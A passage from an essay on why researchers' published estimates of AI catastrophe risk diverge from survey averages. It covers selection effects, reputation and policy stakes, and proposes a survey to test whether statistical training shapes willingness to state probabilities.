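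People's views of AI probably matter more than their training. Someone who thinks AI is harmless rarely has a reason to announce a probability, while someone who expects a disaster has a strong one. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think in credences, and 800 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% while the other 200 put it at 30%. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second publish their estimates, the public will hear from only 76 people, 16 who say 1% and 60 who say 30%. The average published estimate will be about 24%, although the average among all the researchers is 6.8%.

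Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% among researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who were asked nearly the same question. The study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

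Reputation could explain why researchers who give probabilities in anonymous surveys don't state them in public. A colleague who announces a 10% chance of extinction may look careless in a statistics department, while someone who refuses to give any number may look evasive on a safety team. But this explanation overlaps with the thesis that training explains who states numbers, because people learn from their training what their colleagues will respect. A researcher who privately thinks in credences might keep quiet because everyone else in the department took the same statistics courses.

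The policy stakes affect both sides, since a high number helps people who want AI development to slow down, and people who oppose a slowdown can gain by calling every number meaningless. In Field's survey, people's views on how soon companies should build very advanced AI were closely related to how seriously they took the risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Two of the 12 people who told AI Impacts why they had declined its 2024 survey said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, too, is mainly about how governments might use the estimates.

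### A survey that could test the thesis

None of these surveys measured what respondents think a probability is, so we can't tell whether someone who skips the question objects to giving a number, doubts the scenario or is busy. A better survey would recruit machine learning researchers, statisticians, economists and LessWrong readers, and pay enough that most of them respond.

The study would begin with questions unrelated to AI. Does a coin that has landed, but that nobody has looked at, have a 50% chance of being heads? Is there a probability that people will land on Mars before 2050? Respondents could give a number, give a range, or tick a box saying that the question has no meaningful answer. Separate questions would measure their views of AI without using percentages, for example by asking whether they think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe this century. The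 researchers would then ask for the probability of extinction by AI before 2100, with the same three options.

If the thesis is right, people who reject a probability for the Mars landing should also reject one for AI, and more often than others with the same views of AI. To measure the effect of reputation, the researchers could tell a random half of the respondents, before they answer, that their answers will appear under their names. If 10% of the anonymous respondents and 20% of the named ones refuse, about 200 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

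A link between people's theory of probability and their refusal to state numbers still wouldn't prove that training caused either. People who dislike speculative numbers may choose to study statistics, and people who enjoy them may end up on LessWrong. Giving a random group of respondents a short lesson on credences or on long-run frequencies would be a weak test, because an hour's reading is a poor substitute for years of study, and the short texts in Field's survey changed very little. A more informative study would put the same questions to students before and after a first course in statistics, machine learning or decision theory, and compare them with similar students who applied but didn't get a place.
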